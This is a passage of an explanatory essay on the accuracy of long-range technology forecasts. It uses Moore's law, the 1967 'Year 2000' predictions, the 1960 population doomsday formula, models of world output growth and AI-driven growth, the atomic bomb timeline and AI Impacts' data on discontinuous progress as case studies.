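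The growing research effort hidden behind such a trend gives at least some warning about how the trend might end. Suppose research effort had stopped growing in 2014. With E at 0.8, density would have risen 14-fold over the next decade instead of 32-fold, and it would have taken a little over 14 years to reach the level expected in ten. An end to the growth in spending would have slowed progress gradually, whereas a physical limit can stop it much more abruptly.

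### What broke, and who expected it

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, and people used "Moore's law" loosely for all these improvements. The first to slow was the improvement in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Desktop processors reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and two decades later the fastest ran at only about 6. As transistors shrank, they leaked too much current for engineers to keep lowering the voltage, and without lower voltages, chips with higher clock speeds ran too hot.

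Engineers correctly identified heat as an obstacle to faster chips, but the industry's official forecast extended the trend in clock speeds anyway. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, warned that chips would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if the trends continued. The industry's roadmap from the same year projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010.

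The cost per transistor is closer to Moore's original subject. Some analysts think it stopped falling, or nearly did, after the chip generation of about 2012. Intel disputed this for its own chips, and outsiders can't easily check because manufacturing costs are commercial secrets. By then, people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades, and Bloom and colleagues remark that there always seems to be such discussion. These repeated predictions don't help anyone work out when the end will come, even though one will eventually be right.

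Transistor density kept rising after clock speeds stalled, so a forecaster in 2000 could have been right about density and still badly wrong about processor speed. An accurate density forecast would not have helped anyone planning software that needed a 10-gigahertz processor.

### One hundred innovations

Testing whether feedback makes a field more predictable requires comparing many fields, ideally using forecasts that the same people made at the same time. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

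Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet" and 5 meant roughly "what were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, later graded the list himself and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

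Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were highly likely. That statement is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher chance than that, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

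Albright divided the list into nine fields, including defence, aerospace, materials, biotechnology and health. The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than about half in any other field.

The 80% success rate in computing is weaker evidence than it looks that feedback makes progress predictable. If each field had about eleven forecasts, each with a 40% chance of success, luck alone would give at least one of the nine fields nine or more correct forecasts about once in twenty tries. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, but those in computing were not, so their record is closer to one large success than to many small ones. Cheap electronics helped most of them come true, and many would have failed together if chips had stopped improving in 1975.

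### Why computing came out ahead

Albright's own explanation is that the technologies behind computing and communication were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Albright adds that falling costs made experiments cheaper, which let more people contribute and kept the trend going.

Other fields had visible trends too, so they can't be the whole explanation. The economist John Kay argues that the Hudson Institute projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs forward from 1966, and so expected far more than happened. Such a projection would have been too low only in electronics. So Kahn and Wiener used much the same method across fields, but most of the trends slowed down while the one in electronics continued.

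Kay's point also exposes a weakness in the test. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 counts as correct whether it arrives in 1975 or 1999, so the scoring penalises forecasters for expecting too much progress but not for expecting too little. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the four best-rated forecasts, would have come true even if chips had improved far more slowly. Much of computing's high score may therefore reflect how fast the field moved more than whether anyone could have predicted its speed.

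Investment is another plausible cause. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in semiconductors grew faster than in any other part of the economy. American spending on space, by contrast, peaked in 1966, the year before the book came out. The use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining was among the worst-rated forecasts. The United States tested this but gave it up, largely because of fallout and public opposition. Kay adds that automated grocery stores were feasible but nobody wanted them. These innovations stalled for lack of money, permission or customers rather than for lack of a discovery.

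Human hibernation, the subject of two of the four worst-rated forecasts, is a much better example of a missing breakthrough. In 1967 there was no trend to extrapolate, and no partial success that people could have sold to pay for the next one.

The number of separate steps probably helped too. Mollick (2006) attributes most of the growth in transistors per chip to larger chips, finer lines, cleverer design and technical innovation. Progress in one could offset a delay in another. Individual technologies often improve much less evenly. A study of 26 technologies in six markets, reported in AIwire's *The Sweet Spot of Research & Development*, found that performance usually jumped and then stood still. The average wait between improvements was almost 20 years in incandescent lighting and less than two in optical fibre. When the jumps are small and frequent, they can still add up to a fairly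 smooth curve.

Computing may also have had easier forecasts. Businesses already used computers in 1967, and a forecast that this use would become "pervasive" was vague enough to be easily met. But other fields had vague forecasts too, such as new techniques for keeping fit, on which Albright's experts disagreed sharply. And one of the best-rated forecasts in communications, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, was quite specific. Vagueness probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

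Of these explanations, sustained investment and many small steps have the best support. Feedback very likely helped sustain the investment, but we can't use the list to separate its effect from those of the other factors, because computing was the only field that had all of them at once.

### Later reviews

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) later scored a larger collection of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also observed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, which agrees with Albright, but they found nothing in their data to explain why.

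Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test. She took forecasts from 16 documents, each with a horizon of at least ten years, and could check 435 of them. The event generally had to happen within 30% of the forecast's horizon from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years in either direction. Events that happened too early counted as failures. Only 12 of the 32 forecasts she checked from *The Year 2000* succeeded.

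Success rates were almost the same at every horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the permitted error grew with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success. The flat rate therefore suggests that errors in dates grow roughly in proportion to how far ahead people look.

Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But half of the 38 successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. Without that report, the trend success rate drops to 37%, about the same as for forecasts from computer models. The expert forecasts all came from one 1964 study by the think tank RAND, and some were hard to score. For example, one predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942.

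A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how strictly the predictions are graded. Hines reports that Kurzweil, whose argument for accelerating returns relies heavily on computing, claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions strictly and got 7%. Luu attributes the poor result partly to the assumption that exponential progress must continue, and partly to generous rounding up. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts that transistors will get cheaper may wrongly predict what people will build with them.

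Mullins did not report results for computing separately, but technology forecasts as a whole succeeded 37% of the time, in the middle of her six subjects. Population forecasts did best, at 41%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%, even though both population and the economy grow from their own past levels. The forecasting method may explain part of the difference, since just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly overall.

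## World population and output, and a doomsday forecast for November 2026

In November 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois forecast that the number of people on Earth would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out, it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday. But the calculation behind it was real. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted them with the formula

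N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the date had a stated error of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is almost exactly one, population doubles each time the number of years left until 2026.87 halves. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, 67 years before that date, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17.

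Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that a larger human population grows faster per head, because people communicate and cooperate and so get better at overcoming hazards as their numbers rise. On this view, food would never run out, and our descendants would instead be "squeezed to death".

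They also calculated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they chose the formula after seeing later data that none of these rulers had. Nautilus reports a less flattering example from an October 2026 essay in Science by the economist Javier Birchenall. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

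### How people and ideas multiply each other

Von Foerster and colleagues had an equation but no economic explanation for it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one with two parts. First, finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Second, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because when incomes rose, population grew until crowding on a fixed amount of land pushed incomes back down.

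Kremer put land's share of output at about a third, as a generous estimate. In his model, a 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people. Technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population grows three times as fast as technology, so population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own size. This means the feedback strength, E, is 2. Von Foerster's fitted exponent gives 2.01.

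Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In 10,000 BCE there were about 4 million people, and the population grew by 0.0045% a year. By 1800 there were 900 million, growing by about 0.6% a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology advanced faster in those with larger starting populations. This comparison is useful because the world has only one population history, and many other things rose over the same period.

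### Why the formula reaches infinity

The finite date follows from the growth law dA/dt = g · A^E whenever E is above one. Start at A = 1 and divide both sides by A^E, so that everything involving A is on one side:

A^(−E) dA = g dt

Integrating from 1 up to a target level M gives the time needed to reach it:

t = (1 − M^(1−E)) / (g · (E − 1))

With E above one, the exponent 1 − E is negative, so M^(1−E) shrinks towards zero as the target rises. Even an infinite target therefore takes only 1 / (g · (E − 1)) years to reach. For example, when E = 2, doubling the level doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years.

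The same formula works for E below 1, where the time grows without limit as the target rises. At E = 1 it becomes t = ln(M) / g. The table uses g = 0.5 a year, a fast starting rate chosen for illustration.

| Target | E = 0.8 | E = 1.0 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise | 5.8 years | 4.6 years | 3.7 years |
| Thousandfold rise | 30 years | 14 years | 7.5 years |
| Millionfold rise | 148 years | 28 years | 9.4 years |
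| Infinity | never | never | 10 years |

Suppose a forecaster knows only that some technology will transform the economy once it has improved by between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The date is uncertain by almost 120 years if E is 0.8, but by only about two years if E is 1.2. With strong feedback, it is much less important to know exactly how much improvement is needed.

But the forecaster has to know E. Raising E from 0.8 to 1.2 brings the millionfold date forward from 148 years away to about nine. Small errors in E matter even when it is certainly above one. The projection reaches infinity in 10 years if E is 1.2, 20 years if it is 1.1 and 40 years if it is 1.05.

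Von Foerster and colleagues' date was less secure than it looked, even though two thousand years of data had apparently solved this problem by fixing their exponent to within 1%. When E is 2, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. Population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, so it would become infinite about 50 years after the middle of that decade, or around 2015. That is outside their stated range, although it uses the same growth law. The range also depended on the law continuing to hold.

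### Thirty good years

For a while the formula predicted population well. Nautilus quotes Birchenall's finding that it beat conventional demographic projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to fail around 1993, when population fell below the predicted curve.

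The feedback had weakened long before that. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula kept looking accurate because its estimates had started out too low and took three decades to catch up with the real population. Compared with the population figures in Kremer's table, it was 11% too low in both 1970 and 1980, and 6% too low in 1990.

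A forecaster comparing growth rates could have seen the problem by the early 1980s, about a decade before the totals showed any shortfall. The formula implies that average growth rose from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Actual growth fell from 2.0% to 1.9% and then 1.8% over the same decades.

The formula gives about 205 billion people for 1 January 2026. The UN's estimate for that July, as reported in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), was 8.3 billion, about a twenty-fifth of that. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The equation gave better population forecasts than the professionals did for a couple of decades, but its doomsday date was worthless.

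### The link that broke

People still have ideas, and better technology still raises output, but higher output no longer leads to more people. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to Kurier.

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration itself causes this. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, output grows faster than population and incomes rise. At low incomes, extra money helps more children survive, but at high incomes families have fewer children, for reasons that include education and the value of parents' time. The rise in incomes that the feedback produces therefore eventually weakens it.

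Kremer's figures also show how much feedback was lost. One version of his model could match both ancient and modern growth if 1% better existing technology raised the rate of new technology by 0.4%, and 1% more people raised it by 1.2%. When 1% better technology supported 3% more people, the total feedback strength was 0.4 + 3 × 1.2, or 4. (This is higher than the earlier figure of 2 because it measures technology instead of population, but both give the same date for infinity.) Without the feedback through population, only 0.4 is left, and growth slows unless the number of researchers rises for some other reason. The exact figures depend on Kremer's assumption that modern growth is in a steady state, but with any similar figures, most of the feedback went through population.

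It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted this in 1960. World totals showed no sign of it, because growth was still speeding up. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says nobody knew the all-time peak in growth was so close.

But the economic demographer Dean Spears says in the same article that specialists already knew population was growing because fewer people were dying young, not because families were getting larger. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that halving the birth rate would stop population growth, which means births were about twice as common as deaths. Population grew by about 1.8% a year in the 1950s, so there must have been about 3.6 births a year for every hundred people. At that birth rate, population could grow by at most 3.6% a year even if nobody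 died, and the formula requires faster growth than that from about 2000.

So the curve could not have held until 2026 unless birth rates rose, and readers could have worked this out from the paper. Some of them wrote to Science calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". But this argument only gives the latest date by which the curve had to fail, and the slowdown came more than 30 years before that. Knowing that the formula had to fail also didn't help the demographers make better forecasts for the 1970s.

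MacEachern remarks that the world did what the paper recommended, since the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The forecast may therefore have helped to prevent the growth it predicted, whereas Moore's forecast for chips may have helped to make itself come true. Fear of overpopulation contributed to China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisation campaign, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without those policies.

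### World output with the noise put in

Economic growth slowed much less than population growth. A richer world can spend more on factories, education and research even if it does not have more children. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) asked whether output follows the same kind of accelerating curve. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In his estimates, measured in 1990 dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

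He explains the acceleration with a simple example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest and adds four units to each input. Each input rises from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models since the 1950s avoid this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

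On von Foerster's curve, wars and plagues are only deviations from a fixed path. In Roodman's model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks shift the path itself, as in the random-walk model of solar costs. Roodman fitted the model to the historical estimates, then simulated thousands of alternative histories.

When the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. In a sample of twenty simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047 and the 95% range is 16 years either way. The range is much narrower with a late start because chance has most of its effect early in such a process.

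The range accounts for random shocks and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. On that basis, the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10⁶⁹. That figure is not credible for the world economy, and Roodman doesn't believe it. He regards infinity as a sign that the model stops working beyond the conditions it was fitted to, and takes the result as evidence of instability. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion became a collapse.

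He also checked the model's calibration. For each of 14 dates, he fitted it only to earlier data and looked at where actual output fell in the forecast distribution. In a well-calibrated model, these positions would be spread evenly, with no pattern from one date to the next. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low in the distribution in all four cases since 1990. The model underpredicted the speed of the industrial revolution and overpredicted acceleration afterwards.

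Those recent misses change the date a lot. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with about the 0.55 power of output, which makes E about 1.55. Ignoring randomness, the formula for the time to infinity gives 28 years, from 2019 to 2047, only if output is already growing by about 6.5% a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts infinity about 50 years after 2019, in the late 2060s, which is outside Roodman's range. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), describes the conventional expectation that growth will instead settle at 2.5% a year or less.

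### Curves through guesses

The earlier part of these records is very uncertain. Roodman writes that calling ancient world output "observed" stretches the truth. The different data sets also don't provide much independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the pre-1500 figures in the economist Angus Maddison's series largely to one 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Kremer also used.

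Estimates of early output can be even less direct. As Hanson (2000) explains, the economist Brad De Long found a relationship between population growth and income that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950, and used it to estimate output for earlier periods with no income data. Fitting a curve to his output series therefore partly repeats the fit to population growth.

Kremer defends the use of such data. If a historian underestimates the population in one century, growth into the next century looks too fast, so low population appears to go with rapid growth. Random errors therefore tend to hide the pattern he was looking for. He also argues that McEvedy and Jones thought population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off, so they had no reason to build a smooth acceleration into their estimates. These arguments are a reasonable reply to the charge that the pattern is only noise,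 but they don't establish whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few large steps.

Hanson thinks the economy has passed through a series of growth modes, such as farming and industry, each with a roughly constant rate and each much faster than the last. The physicist Victor Yakovenko also finds that one curve does not fit the whole record. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he refits population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

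Forecasts depend heavily on which of these readings is correct. If growth accelerates smoothly, past data can help predict the date of the next explosion. If it comes in separate modes, growth should continue at about its present rate until another transition, and there have been far too few transitions to estimate when that will be. Much of the debate about the researcher Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* is about which reading is correct. Roodman replied there that growth doesn't have to be exactly proportional to output for the curve to reach infinity, since any E above one is enough. That is correct, but it assumes a single curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

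### Whether AI could restore the link

Some writers think the loop could start again without any rise in birth rates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more labour, capital and technology. Once richer families began having fewer children, higher output no longer led to more labour. This would explain why growth accelerated for so long, and why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years.

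If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, the economy can turn output into labour again by building more computers. A reader of the LessWrong essay *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, which is about the broken link, points out that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population need no longer be the main limit. Davidson considers whether output could then grow by more than 30% a year. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion, although he expects the explosion to stop well short of infinity.

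The argument depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If some essential part of research still needs people, their number will limit the whole process, however many AI systems there are. Electricity, materials or the time it takes to run experiments could also replace population as the limit. Birchenall applies the lesson of 1960 to AI in an essay that Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* also covers. He accepts that the present pace of progress may be real and significant, but says it does not make constant acceleration inevitable.

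Even if AI does restore the link, forecasters can't get the date from the old curves. Roodman's 2047 comes from a history in which people had to be born, fed and taught before they could contribute ideas, whereas a data centre takes a few years to build. A loop that runs through AI would have its own E and starting growth rate, and forecasters would have to estimate both from a few years of data. Even with two thousand years of data, the relationship that von Foerster and colleagues measured began to break down within a decade.

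## Nuclear fission and the frequency of sudden jumps

Anyone forecasting atomic energy in the 1930s had no past trend to extend, unlike forecasters of world population, who had a long one that eventually misled them. The practical use of atomic energy depends on fission, in which a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atoms, splits the nucleus of a heavy atom and releases energy. Nobody knew that this happened until December 1938, six and a half years before the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

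### What a forecaster could know in 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends this remark, often quoted as a great misjudgement, as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right about that method. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, so very few protons hit it, and the machine used far more energy than the collisions released.

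Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* explains that Rutherford understood very well how much energy atoms contained. The historian John Jenkin, cited by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford also saw that neutrons might be a better way to release it, but played down the prospect of atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not believe his own forecast, which is the best-known one about atomic energy.

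On 12 September, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. According to *Anniversary*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, he thought of a better method the same day. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, in a chain reaction. But Szilard knew of no such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied mainly on reactions in beryllium and carbon that would not have worked, so ignoring it was reasonable at the time.

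In 1933, people could know that atoms held enormous energy and that neutrons might release it, but they couldn't know whether any material would keep the process going. A sensible forecaster could only have guessed the yearly chance of a discovery. A guess of 2% gives a 90% range of about two and a half to 150 years for the wait. Fission was discovered five years later, within that range, but the range was so wide that a government could have done almost nothing with it.

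The discovery of fission could easily have come sooner. Enrico Fermi's team began splitting uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the atoms were breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Ord (2022) remarks in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the idea was obvious in retrospect, yet physicists and chemists missed it for four years. The German chemist Otto Hahn recognised fission in December 1938.

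### The multiplication factor

The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A uranium atom typically releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but some escape and others are absorbed by atoms that don't split. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station.

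If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. About 81 doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. In a bomb, 81 generations take less than a millionth of a second. For any fixed k above one, the rate of new fissions is proportional to the number already under way, so the feedback strength, E, is one and growth is exponential.

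A larger lump of uranium has a higher k, because a smaller share of its neutrons reaches the surface and escapes. The amount needed to bring k up to one is the critical mass.

A fission chain reaction grows extremely fast and follows a simple law, but that did not make the discovery of fission predictable. When Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, he had no way to tell whether k, the multiplication factor, could exceed one in any real material.

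### From the discovery to the bomb

News of fission became public in January 1939. Physicists could calculate how much energy each split released, but they didn't yet know whether it released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. At that point, a reasonable forecast for a bomb ranged from a few years to never.

By late April, a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had measured the neutrons and found enough for a chain reaction. This one measurement resolved an uncertainty that had remained through five years of thinking about chain reactions. It was still unclear how much uranium a bomb would need and whether anyone could separate that much.

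The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists the British government had set up to study the idea, answered the first of these questions in 1941. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the committee put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about ten kilograms, small enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and expected that a bomb could be ready in about two years. In the United States, the physicist Arthur Compton predicted in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that a chain reaction could supply radioactive material for use as a weapon no earlier than 1943, at least a year after the first successful reaction.

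The first reactor started on 2 December 1942, which fits Compton's timing. It worked at the first attempt, partly because physicists can measure k in an arrangement of uranium that is too small or too impure to sustain a reaction, and see how far it falls below one. Fermi's team had found a value of about 0.87 in 1941, and then spent a year obtaining purer materials and improving the layout. Their measurements showed how much progress remained, while Szilard had no such measurement in 1933.

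After the reactor, a fair forecast for the first bomb was perhaps two to five years, and it took a little over two and a half. By the end of 1944 the forecasts were very precise. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, expected enough material for a test in early July 1945 and a bomb of a simpler design around 1 August. The test took place on 16 July, and the United States dropped the simpler bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

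The MAUD Committee had forecast two years, but the wait was four, so the error was half the actual wait. Groves's forecast for the test, made about 200 days ahead, was off by about 5% of the wait. Forecasts improved so much because most of the remaining work was building things whose design people already understood.

### What stayed uncertain

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the reaction, was the hardest thing to plan. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest because the two forms behave identically. According to Ord, separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. When the critical mass was already roughly known, the MAUD Committee estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. The Americans spent nearly $500 million, more than twenty times that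 estimate, on just one of their separation methods.

Nobody knew which separation method would succeed either, so the Americans tried several at once, along with a route through plutonium, an artificial element that reactors produce. Trying several methods at once is very expensive, but it makes a date more reliable. If four methods each have an independent 50% chance of working by the deadline, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Centrifuges, the most obvious method, ran into trouble in three countries during the war, and small teams made them work afterwards with techniques that already existed. Centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives.

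Politics caused as much delay as physics. For about three years a poorly run committee oversaw the American programme, and its head filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a visiting physicist from the British programme, discovered this and helped get the work moving. Over the next three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three. Ord treats the war as a kind of natural experiment, because all five major powers had a bomb programme and only one finished in time. The discovery of fission made a bomb possible for all of them, but a forecaster still had to predict which governments would pay for it.

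The project's scientists could predict the date of the test to within a couple of weeks, but the strength of the explosion was uncertain until it happened. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that their estimates varied widely and that some expected the bomb to fail completely.

### How big the jump was

Over about a thousand years, the energy explosives released per kilogram rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

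Grace (2015) attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear reactions store roughly a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, with almost nothing in between, and a bomb below the critical mass hardly explodes. One reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible and that the United States later built one equivalent to only ten tons of TNT. But even that weapon was light enough to release far more energy per kilogram than a chemical explosive.

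The critical mass also explains less of the jump in explosive power than it seems to. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the sudden start of a single chain reaction, which some writers use as a model for AI, from the sudden improvement in explosives as a technology. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually between 1938 and 1945, each year's improvement would have equaled about a thousand years of earlier progress.

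Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness, so a planner who tracked only the cost of explosive power might not have noticed anything unusual in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to produce per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 with development included. TNT itself cost about $10,400 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb.

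### How often trends jump

Nuclear weapons are a memorable case, so they are a poor guide to how common such jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends (37 in one summary), from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. A researcher then judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning a clear break from a well-established trend rather than a surprise in patchy data.

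*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large robust discontinuities. The table gives AI Impacts' estimate of the size of each.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
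| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
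| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events caused moderate robust discontinuities: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a set of pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events produced apparent jumps, but the trends were too unclear for the researchers to give these jumps much weight.

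Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance when cold enough, show how the calculation works. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986, when it reached 35 kelvin. Theory at the time seemed to put the limit at about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that worked at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 140 years.

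After that jump, AI Impacts found a much faster rate of 5.7 kelvin a year. At ordinary pressure, however, the record stayed at 133 kelvin from 1993 until a team in Texas reached 151, as Sabine's Newsletter reported in March 2026. Extending the fast rate would have been natural, since sharp changes in the rate of progress often came with jumps in AI Impacts' data, but it would have put the record past room temperature by about 2021. The slow rate from before the jump would have given about 147 kelvin in 2026, which is much closer to the actual record.

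A discontinuity in one trend can be a predictable result of steady progress in another. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic because they could not fly far enough. In 1919 one finally made the first non-stop flight across, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Forecasters could have expected this jump if they had followed the speed and range of aircraft and not just ocean crossings. Grace makes a similar point about long-range missiles.

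### What the sample can bear

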